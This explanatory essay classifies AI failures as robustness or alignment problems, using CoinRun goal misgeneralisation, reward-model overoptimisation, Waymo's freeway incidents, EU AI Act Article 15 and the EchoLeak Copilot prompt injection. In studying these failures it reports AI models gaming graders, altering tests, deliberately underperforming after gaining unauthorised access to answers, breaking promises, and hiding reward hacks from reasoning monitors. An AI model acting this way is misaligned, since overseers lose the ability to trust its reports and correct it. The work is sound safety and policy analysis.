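Langosco and colleagues also checked whether their agent was aiming for the wall or just going right. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's "critic", the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

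Once the researchers knew about the problem, they could easily reduce it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

### A formal test for lost skill

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through a test. On one explanation, the agent is pursuing some goal R. On the other, it is a "device" d that follows fixed responses without pursuing anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible goals or devices:

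p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × (prior probability of R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × (prior probability of d)

If an agent earns little reward in the new setting, it has misgeneralised its goal when p_agent is on average larger than p_device, and has lost its skill when p_device is larger.

They tried this on example paths in a small grid. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means the explanation makes the path more probable.

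| Behaviour in the new setting | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The first two rows have the same probability in the last column, so the comparison only detects whether an agent has a goal. The low reward shows that the goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that it is hard to say in advance how probable each goal is. Nobody could run it on an email assistant, but it shows what kind of evidence to look for.

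### Later findings in agents and language models

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in an unfamiliar setting behaved less erratically than might be expected. The researchers trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Some agents were trained on one such goal, and others on two in sequence. Each agent was then tested with 276 pairs of objects, although it had trained with only one object at a time.

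Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs of objects they had held back. For 89.73% of these pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second, so a developer who looked only at the last stage of training could be wrong about what an agent would pursue. The agents were small networks in simple mazes. Language models are also trained in several stages, but it is unclear whether their goals build up in the same way.

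Evidence from language models points more towards erratic failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the email assistant always books an appointment seven days early. In squared days, its bias² is 49 and its variance is 0. If it instead books seven days early half the time and seven days late the other half, its average is right, so its bias² is 0 and its variance is 49. The total error is the same in both cases, but only the first assistant behaves as if it had a consistent aim.

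Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the prediction needs testing again.

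Their measure is better at ruling out a wrong goal than at showing that a model has one. An assistant that counts weeks from the wrong starting date might book every appointment exactly a week late. All of its error would be bias, even though it was aiming for the right day and had a false belief about the calendar.

Language models can also acquire bad aims that affect their behaviour well outside the situations in their training examples. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralisation as two ways models generalise unexpectedly. The comparison is loose, because the insecure code that made GPT-4o hostile was bad training material, whereas the rewards in CoinRun were correct.

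*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when an agent works on a long task, even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Developers can score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer, but the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it catches an agent with the wrong objective. It might miss one like the CoinRun agent, because each of that agent's jumps was good and an inspector who judged them one at a time would have found little to correct.

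### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Both kinds of failure could explain a recent case on public roads. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The closure was an unusual event outside the cars, but the cars that entered it were themselves a hazard to the people working there.

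*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

More is known about the causes of similar incidents in the spring, which Waymo described to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them, which looks like a lack of skill. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

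That "and/or" leaves open whether the cars lacked a skill or had their priorities wrong. Waymo's software update in June addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The update was sensible, but because Waymo made the changes together, nobody could tell from the results which one mattered. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after these corrections. The corrections were therefore insufficient, but the November incidents may have had a different cause.

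The cause of the November incidents is less clear. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed them to unusual circumstances and was still developing a remedy. The cars may have failed to recognise the closures, or recognised them and driven in anyway.

Even a wrong priority would not prove that the cars had misgeneralised a goal, because engineers might have set the priority by hand, which would make it a specification mistake. The case would be closer to the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun if the software had learned the priority from driving in which swerving away from a hazard was always right.

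Waymo issued a second recall at the same time, after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This failure seems easier to classify because the car had been obeying the officer. The problem was probably how it handled the missing information rather than its goals.

### Two proposals for classifying the failures

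Suppose mishap B had gone differently. In training, every customer wanted the earliest free appointment, and the assistant earned a good score for giving customers what they wanted. It learned to fill the earliest slot. The new customer asks for Thursday of week 41, which is three weeks away. The assistant works out the date correctly, then moves somebody's lunch and books the customer for nine o'clock tomorrow. This differs from mishap C because the scores in training were right.

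Someone could call both versions robustness failures because a change outside the assistant triggered them. Langosco and colleagues originally called goal misgeneralisation "objective robustness failure", which offers some support for this view. The remedies are also alike. More varied dates in training would probably have prevented the original mishap, and including a few customers who wanted later appointments might have prevented the variant, much as moving the coin in a few training levels did in CoinRun.

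But it is odd to call the trigger a hazard. A coin in the middle of a level is harmless, and so is a customer asking to come in three weeks. The word also obscures the fact that failures of skill and failures of goals can change differently as systems improve. A more capable assistant would be less likely to misread the date, but it might be even better at clearing the calendar for an appointment that nobody asked for. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incapable one risks only accidents. Accidents can still be serious, though, and a road worker is in the same danger from a car that does not recognise the cones as from one that gives them too little weight.

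The alternative is to call the variant an alignment failure, because the goal was wrong all along. By the end of training, the CoinRun agent would already have run past a misplaced coin. Moving the coin only revealed the wrong goal, so Hendrycks and colleagues' remark that rare events could "cause" systems to pursue incorrect goals fits this case badly. The definition in *Pragmatic AI Safety* also supports this answer, since it counts a model that "operationally" pursues the wrong goal as an inherent hazard.

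However, saying that a goal was "wrong all along" can be an overstatement. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way). The agent's goal was wrong only if the developers meant it to seek the line rather than the color yellow, and nothing in the training settled which they meant. If they had never considered the question, it would be fairer to call the goal incomplete.

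Some failures involve both a model's skill and its goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the split between the two a sensible way to describe behaviour, but presents a remedy that reduces both kinds of failure. The remedy teaches agents that set their own intermediate targets to judge more accurately which ones they can reach. An agent that judges this badly lacks a skill, and so it pursues targets it should have rejected.

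Alignment is still the better label for the variant, provided there is evidence that the assistant has kept its skill and is consistently using it for something else.

### Observations that would decide a case

The firm can look for that evidence by changing one thing at a time and repeating each test, so it does not mistake a chance error for a pattern.

| Test | If the assistant cannot read the date | If it is aiming for the earliest slot |
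|---|---|---|
| Ask it which date "Thursday of week 41" is | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Send the same request with the date written normally | Books the right day | Still books too early |
| Fill all the early slots | Makes the same mistakes as before | Moves other appointments or takes the next free slot |
| Train it on more week-number dates | Mistakes become rarer | Still books too early |

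The second test is the most useful because it removes only the unfamiliar format. The third test is the firm's equivalent of the permeable wall. If the firm blocks one route to a result and the assistant finds another, the assistant is probably aiming for that result, since a merely confused assistant would have no reason to adapt.

In Waymo's case, the cars' records would show whether skill or priorities were at fault. A car lacked the skill to recognise a closure if its software had not registered it before the car drove in, and had the wrong priorities if the software had registered the closure and still chose the closed lane. Engineers could check the second explanation by replaying the scene in simulation without the other hazard the car was avoiding. If the car then stayed out of the closed lane, it could recognise the closure well enough, and the fault lay in how it weighed the closure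 against the other hazard.

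## Whether a model that exploits its reward counts as an outside attacker

In the coin game, the agent learned the wrong goal from correct training scores. In mishap C, the scores were wrong because the reward model rated an empty inbox highly however the email assistant had emptied it. The assistant learned to exploit this error through training, without any outsider looking for it.

### How training finds errors in the scoring

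Training repeats scoring and adjustment many times, so a small scoring error can make the behaviour it favours common. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of behaviour in a thousand, such as deleting mail. The error would hardly matter if the assistant behaved at random. But once the assistant happens to delete some mail and scores well, the next round makes deletion more common, and after enough rounds the error may determine most of what the assistant does.

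Hendrycks and colleagues discuss reward exploitation under alignment, but the remedy they propose comes from robustness. In one of their examples, a program scored well in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. If one neural network defines the goal and another must maximise it, the second has an incentive to find and exploit the first one's errors, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. They conclude that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

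Whether the assistant is an external hazard depends on where the assessor draws the system boundary.

| What the assessor examines | Where the assistant is | Classification of mishap C |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model alone | Outside | Robustness failure, because the reward model did not withstand an external hazard |
| The whole training process | Inside | Alignment failure, because the process produced a model with the wrong goal |
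| The finished assistant at the firm | It is the system under examination | Alignment failure, because the hazard comes from the assistant |

An engineer who maintains the reward model needs the narrow boundary, drawn around the reward model alone, because it shows what to repair. The firm doesn't need it, because the supplier kept the reward model and the firm is affected only by the assistant's tendency to delete mail. Making the reward model more robust is therefore a way to make the assistant better aligned, so the same work can count as both robustness and alignment.

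### How true quality rises and then falls

It is hard to measure how far a model has exploited its reward, because people would have to judge a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used its scores to label which answer in each pair was better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score.

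They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a request and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small reward model's score kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. These formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

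Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, which starts at 0. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original language model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both constants can depend on the reward model.

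For best-of-n sampling, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking from more than about 148 answers makes the chosen answer worse on average, although the reward model scores it higher. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per request, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

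Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This resembles the assistant's trouble with unfamiliar dates in mishap B, except that here the unfamiliar inputs come from another model's training. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

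The effect does not require a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a model on preferences without one. These methods have no separate scorer for the trained model to be outside of, so it makes little sense to call the model an outside attacker.

### Whether anything is attacking

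Best-of-n sampling also fits badly with the idea of an attacker, because the language model never changes and never receives a score. All the exploitation comes from choosing among its answers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges that the "adversary" may be a fairly simple optimisation process. Here, the developers run the search themselves, hoping to find good answers.

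This gives them more control than any firm has over criminals. They can stop optimising before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. Another option is to train a new reward model on fresh judgements from time to time. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score.

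Gao and colleagues found no sign that a more capable attacker does more damage, although one would expect it to. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. But they compared only two sizes and thought neither model could deliberately manipulate its scorer. They warned that their formulas might stop working once models could.

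### Models that aim to please the grader

More recent models sometimes take the scorer into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reports that the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The paper also cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

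Such cases are striking, but they do not show how much a model's ordinary good behaviour depends on the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To distinguish them, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader:

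1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They generated a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

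They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to increase capability, with no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it trained on any of the documents. Most of the difference therefore arose because it broke the promise much less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In that case its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, so the model was not simply following its developers.

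A model might also have become more suggestible in general during training. To check this, Højmark and colleagues set up conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law over harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the outcomes of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

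Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that led them to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. For one choice of programming style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues caution that the evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, that most of the tasks were short and simple, and that fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

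These results make "attacker" a more useful description than it was in 2022. If a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, its developer has reason to worry about how it behaves when unobserved, just as with the AI programmer that took shortcuts when reviewers were unlikely to notice.

They also show that a more robust scorer would not be enough. A model that correctly works out what the grader rewards can get full marks, so training cannot penalise its reason for behaving well. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels separated the intended goal from the accidental one. It is much harder to construct a training task that separates getting high marks from doing what the developers want, because the grader also scores that task.

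Further training may make matters worse. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on pleasing the grader as reinforcement learning continues, because that strategy scores well across many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments with measurements.

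### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. If training penalises what the monitor finds, the monitor becomes another scorer for the trained model to exploit.

Google reported an example in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), whose figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed an existing run in which training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, to estimate the effect on that reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

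Suppose the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of them. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 unmentioned. A developer who looked only at the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the scoring, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks, although the affected run was small and not part of any released model. The comparison does not show that the model meant to hide anything. Training may simply have made incriminating words rarer because they lowered the reward, as it can make answers longer when length raises the reward.

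The most effective repair may be to remove the pressure on the monitor, even if an engineer who examined only the monitor would call that pressure external. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, to keep written reasoning useful for detecting misalignment. He adds that reasoning is still becoming harder to monitor for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure from training.

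### Alignment methods that depend on robust parts

FAR.AI's concern about helper models, which developers use to train or check a main model, applies to many alignment methods besides training with a reward model. In 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated the risk that the main model would exploit the helper in several of these methods.

| Method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
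|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people supervise, for example through debates between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing the model with separate tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to fool the helper is high when training maximises the helper's output. An auditing tool is safer because fooling it earns no reward, but developers still in effect select models that pass if they abandon or adjust a training run whenever the tool reports a problem. Google's policy on monitors follows similar reasoning.

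FAR.AI had little confidence that helpers would become robust in time. It pointed to KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. An opponent trained with less than 14% as much computing learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses and beat it 97% of the time. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It preferred to look for "fault-tolerant" alignment methods, which would work even if a model can exploit its helpers. Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection has improved greatly since then, but those results concern attacks on finished models, whereas a reward model has to withstand a whole training run.

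Robust helpers would still not be enough, because even a scorer with no exploitable errors trains a model to pursue whatever objective it measures, including a bad one. Gao and colleagues make a related distinction. Their experiment measured the gap between the reward model and the judgements it learned from. It could not measure the gap between those judgements and what people actually want, because they had defined the gold scores as the truth. They mention a robotic hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the people judging it went by appearances. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but can work against people's wellbeing. A website that counts every click correctly could therefore still train its recommendation system to do harm.

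The argument that alignment methods depend on robust parts therefore still holds despite the objection, but it shows only that robust parts are necessary for those methods to succeed, not that they are sufficient.

### Three explanations for the deleted mail

Mishap C could have arisen in either of the gaps that Gao and colleagues describe. The supplier can find out which by asking the people whose judgements trained the reward model to score a record of the assistant deleting unread mail. The table adds a variant in which the assistant kept the mail throughout training and began deleting it only at the firm.

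| Reward model's score for deletion | People's score for deletion | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The reward model has an error, and training exploited it | Make the reward model more robust, or stop training earlier |
| High | High | The people were judging by the wrong standard, such as how empty the inbox was | Change the instructions for judging |
| Low | Low | The assistant may have behaved well only where it expected a grader | Test how its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader |

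Treating the assistant as an outside attacker helps if the reward model has an error, because the supplier can then search for similar errors before the assistant finds them during training. It would not help if people had rewarded empty inboxes, because a more robust reward model would teach the assistant to delete mail even more reliably.

In the variant, low scores alone would not prove that the assistant was trying to please a grader. It might have misgeneralised some other goal, or met a kind of mail missing from its training. To find out, the supplier could fine-tune one copy to believe that a grader at the firm checks for deleted messages, and another to believe that the grader rewards an empty inbox even though the firm wants its mail kept. If only the second copy deleted mail, the assistant's good behaviour in training would have depended on the grader.

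## How laws, standards and developers use the division

The supplier of the email assistant classifies mishap C mainly to find the right repair. A law attaches duties to its categories, so classification can also determine who must act, how much they must do and how they prove they did it.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some AI systems to be robust. Its robustness clause seems to cover some of a system's own failures but not attacks, which is almost the reverse of the definition in *Pragmatic AI Safety*.

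### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants or banks use to assess credit. The firm's assistant probably would not count as high-risk while it handled invoices and appointments, but it might if the firm used it to sort job applications. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that under draft EU guidelines, a disclaimer would not exempt a general-purpose system whose materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

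The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs.

| | Robustness (paragraph 4) | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must withstand | Errors, faults or inconsistencies "within the system or the environment" | "Attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit its vulnerabilities |
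| How well | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures mentioned | Backups and fail-safe plans | Measures against data poisoning, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes |

In law, robustness covers faults inside the system as well as external hazards, but it excludes attacks, which come under cybersecurity.

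Suppose the assistant sorts job applications and the three mishaps happen again. Hidden instructions in an applicant's CV would fall under paragraph 5, and an unfamiliar date format under paragraph 4. If the assistant deleted applications because an empty inbox had scored well in training, paragraph 4 would arguably cover that too, as a fault within the system. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret it, supports this reading. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the recital, under which robustness measures should prevent or minimise "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour".

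Paragraph 4 also deals with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. If the assistant rejected applicants from one university and then learned from the firm's resulting hires, the data it received from outside would reflect its own bias. This hazard is hard to classify as internal or external, but paragraph 4 covers both kinds.

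Paragraph 5 covers training data poisoned by an attacker, so applying the Act doesn't require deciding whether a backdoor is an external fault or a development fault. However, different rules apply to the two suppliers, even though their models have identical parameters. The text a saboteur planted in one supplier's training data is a cybersecurity matter, while the text that entered the other's by accident falls under robustness or the Act's separate rules on data quality. An inspector who examined only the models could not tell which rules applied.

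Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. An employee who jailbreaks the firm's assistant has permission to use it, so may not be an "unauthorised third party". But the jailbreak could still count among the inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" that paragraph 5 lists. The better reading is probably that permission to use the assistant does not extend to defeating its safeguards, but the text does not settle this.

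### Disagreement over where attacks belong

In the most detailed legal analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. Security researchers make a similar distinction between noise and deliberate forgery. The paper also points to a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents. A power failure could therefore be a cybersecurity matter under the 2019 Act but a robustness matter under the AI Act.

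Gardhouse and colleagues interpret robustness differently. Their discussion of misuse includes a system's ability to keep working as intended while users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the legal requirements into technical checks, also groups attacks, drifting data and broken components under "technical robustness".

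The wording of Article 15 supports Nolte and colleagues, since paragraph 5 mentions attacks and paragraph 4 does not. But a supplier of a high-risk system must satisfy both paragraphs, so it cannot avoid responsibility by arguing about which one applies. The choice between them still affects three narrower matters.

The first is how much the supplier must do. Nolte and colleagues note that the wording on robustness is stricter than the wording on cybersecurity. "As resilient as possible" seems to require more than measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", although paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level of both. A court might well read the two standards as equivalent, since it would be odd for the law to require better protection against inconsistencies such as unusual date formats than against attackers.

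The choice also affects how a supplier proves compliance. If its product also falls under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products, meeting those rules can count as evidence that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The recital that allows this does not apply to the robustness and accuracy requirements. A supplier could reuse its security paperwork for hidden instructions in a CV but would need separate evidence about unfamiliar dates.

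Finally, the choice matters to companies that develop general-purpose models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues find no corresponding duty of robustness. These developers must also test their models against adversaries and reduce systemic risks, which narrows the gap, but an ordinary mistake that never becomes a systemic risk could still fall outside their duties.

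It is less certain whether paragraph 4 covers bad goals. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults and largely leaves out agents that change their objectives or pursue them in unintended ways. Their criticism is strongest for the measures the Act suggests, because a backup copy of the assistant, trained with the same scores, would delete the same applications. But backups are only one way that robustness "may be achieved" under paragraph 4, so a regulator could expect a supplier to correct the training scores instead.

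### Late standards and later deadlines

Article 15 does not specify which disturbances a supplier must test or how much loss of performance is acceptable. Tamponi and colleagues argue that such general wording suits a law covering every kind of AI system but needs detailed standards alongside it. Those standards would have to cover a lot. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) finds eight requirements in Article 15 and a wider range of AI-specific risk sources than in any other article it analyses.

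The duties do not apply yet, partly because those standards are late. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays to standards and to national systems for checking compliance. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

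The firm's supplier therefore has about another year before Article 15 could apply to an assistant that sorts job applications. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so for now the company that trained the model has more legal duties than the company that built the assistant around it.

### Definitions in standards and in the International AI Safety Report

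The main US framework, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), is voluntary. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", a definition it takes from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723. It treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable", but covers adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". The framework thus separates accidents from attacks much as Article 15 does.

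The framework also distinguishes robustness from reliability in the classical engineering sense. Robustness extends to unexpected settings, where NIST wants a system to limit harm to people even if it cannot work normally.

Another international standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally. A system can meet NIST's definition, but the word "variety" in it is vague. Neither definition specifies where the disturbance comes from, so both resemble the view of robustness as stability under a stated change, except that they don't specify the change.

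The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't define properties of systems but sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malfunctions include both unreliable behaviour and loss of control. The table compares how these schemes apply to the original mishaps.

| Scheme | A: hidden instructions | B: unfamiliar dates | C: deleted mail |
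|---|---|---|---|
| *Pragmatic AI Safety* | Robustness | Robustness | Alignment |
| Article 15, if the system is high-risk | Cybersecurity | Robustness | Probably robustness |
| NIST framework | Secure and resilient | Valid and reliable | Valid and reliable |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Probably malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction |

The last three schemes are more similar to one another than to the first. They group the unfamiliar date with the bad goal and treat the attack separately. This suits an authority deciding whether to involve the police or a product inspector. It is less useful to an engineer, because training on more varied dates would not prevent the mail from being deleted.

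### Which company has to act

The AI Act also divides duties among companies, and this division may matter more than the one between robustness and cybersecurity. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish three roles.

| Role | In the example | Main duties | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the language model | Explain the model's abilities and limits; if it poses systemic risk, test and secure it | Training and access to the model |
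| System provider | The supplier of the assistant | Meet Article 15, manage risks and tell customers about robustness and cybersecurity | Filters, tools and instructions |
| Deployer | The firm | Follow the instructions for use, keep logs and monitor the system | Permissions and human checks |

The firm has the lightest duties, although its decisions strongly affect what an agent can do. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a weakness of the Act. The supplier could reduce the problem by specifying safe permissions in its instructions, which the firm would then have to follow.

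Each company also depends on information from the one before it. The model provider must give others a "good understanding" of what its model can and cannot do, but the Act gives them few ways to demand more detail. If the provider disclosed only that its model "may sometimes follow instructions in documents", the supplier would know that the weakness exists but not how often it matters or which tools make it worse.

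Another article requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously, including those from foreseeable misuse. This helps when a harm has several causes, because the supplier has to consider the danger to applicants whether it comes from an attacker, an unusual CV or the assistant's training. But the duty covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, so it could exclude harm from the way a customer connects several agents.

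### Hidden instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a customer's emails and documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security had found it and named it EchoLeak. Hidden instructions in an incoming email could make Copilot reveal information from the customer's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

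The case closely resembles mishap A. Microsoft controlled how Copilot treated the email and how information could leave. Its customers could have restricted what Copilot could read, but they had no practical way to discover the flaw, and nobody could have stopped strangers from sending email.

Article 15, paragraph 5 would govern the case if Copilot were a high-risk system and the article already applied. But a general office assistant might not be high-risk, and the duty did not apply in 2025. Microsoft still dealt with the flaw through the ordinary procedures for software vulnerabilities, in which outside researchers report a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and a public entry records it. Treating prompt injection as a security problem had a clear benefit here, because the researchers knew whom to tell and Microsoft could act without first deciding what Copilot's goals were.

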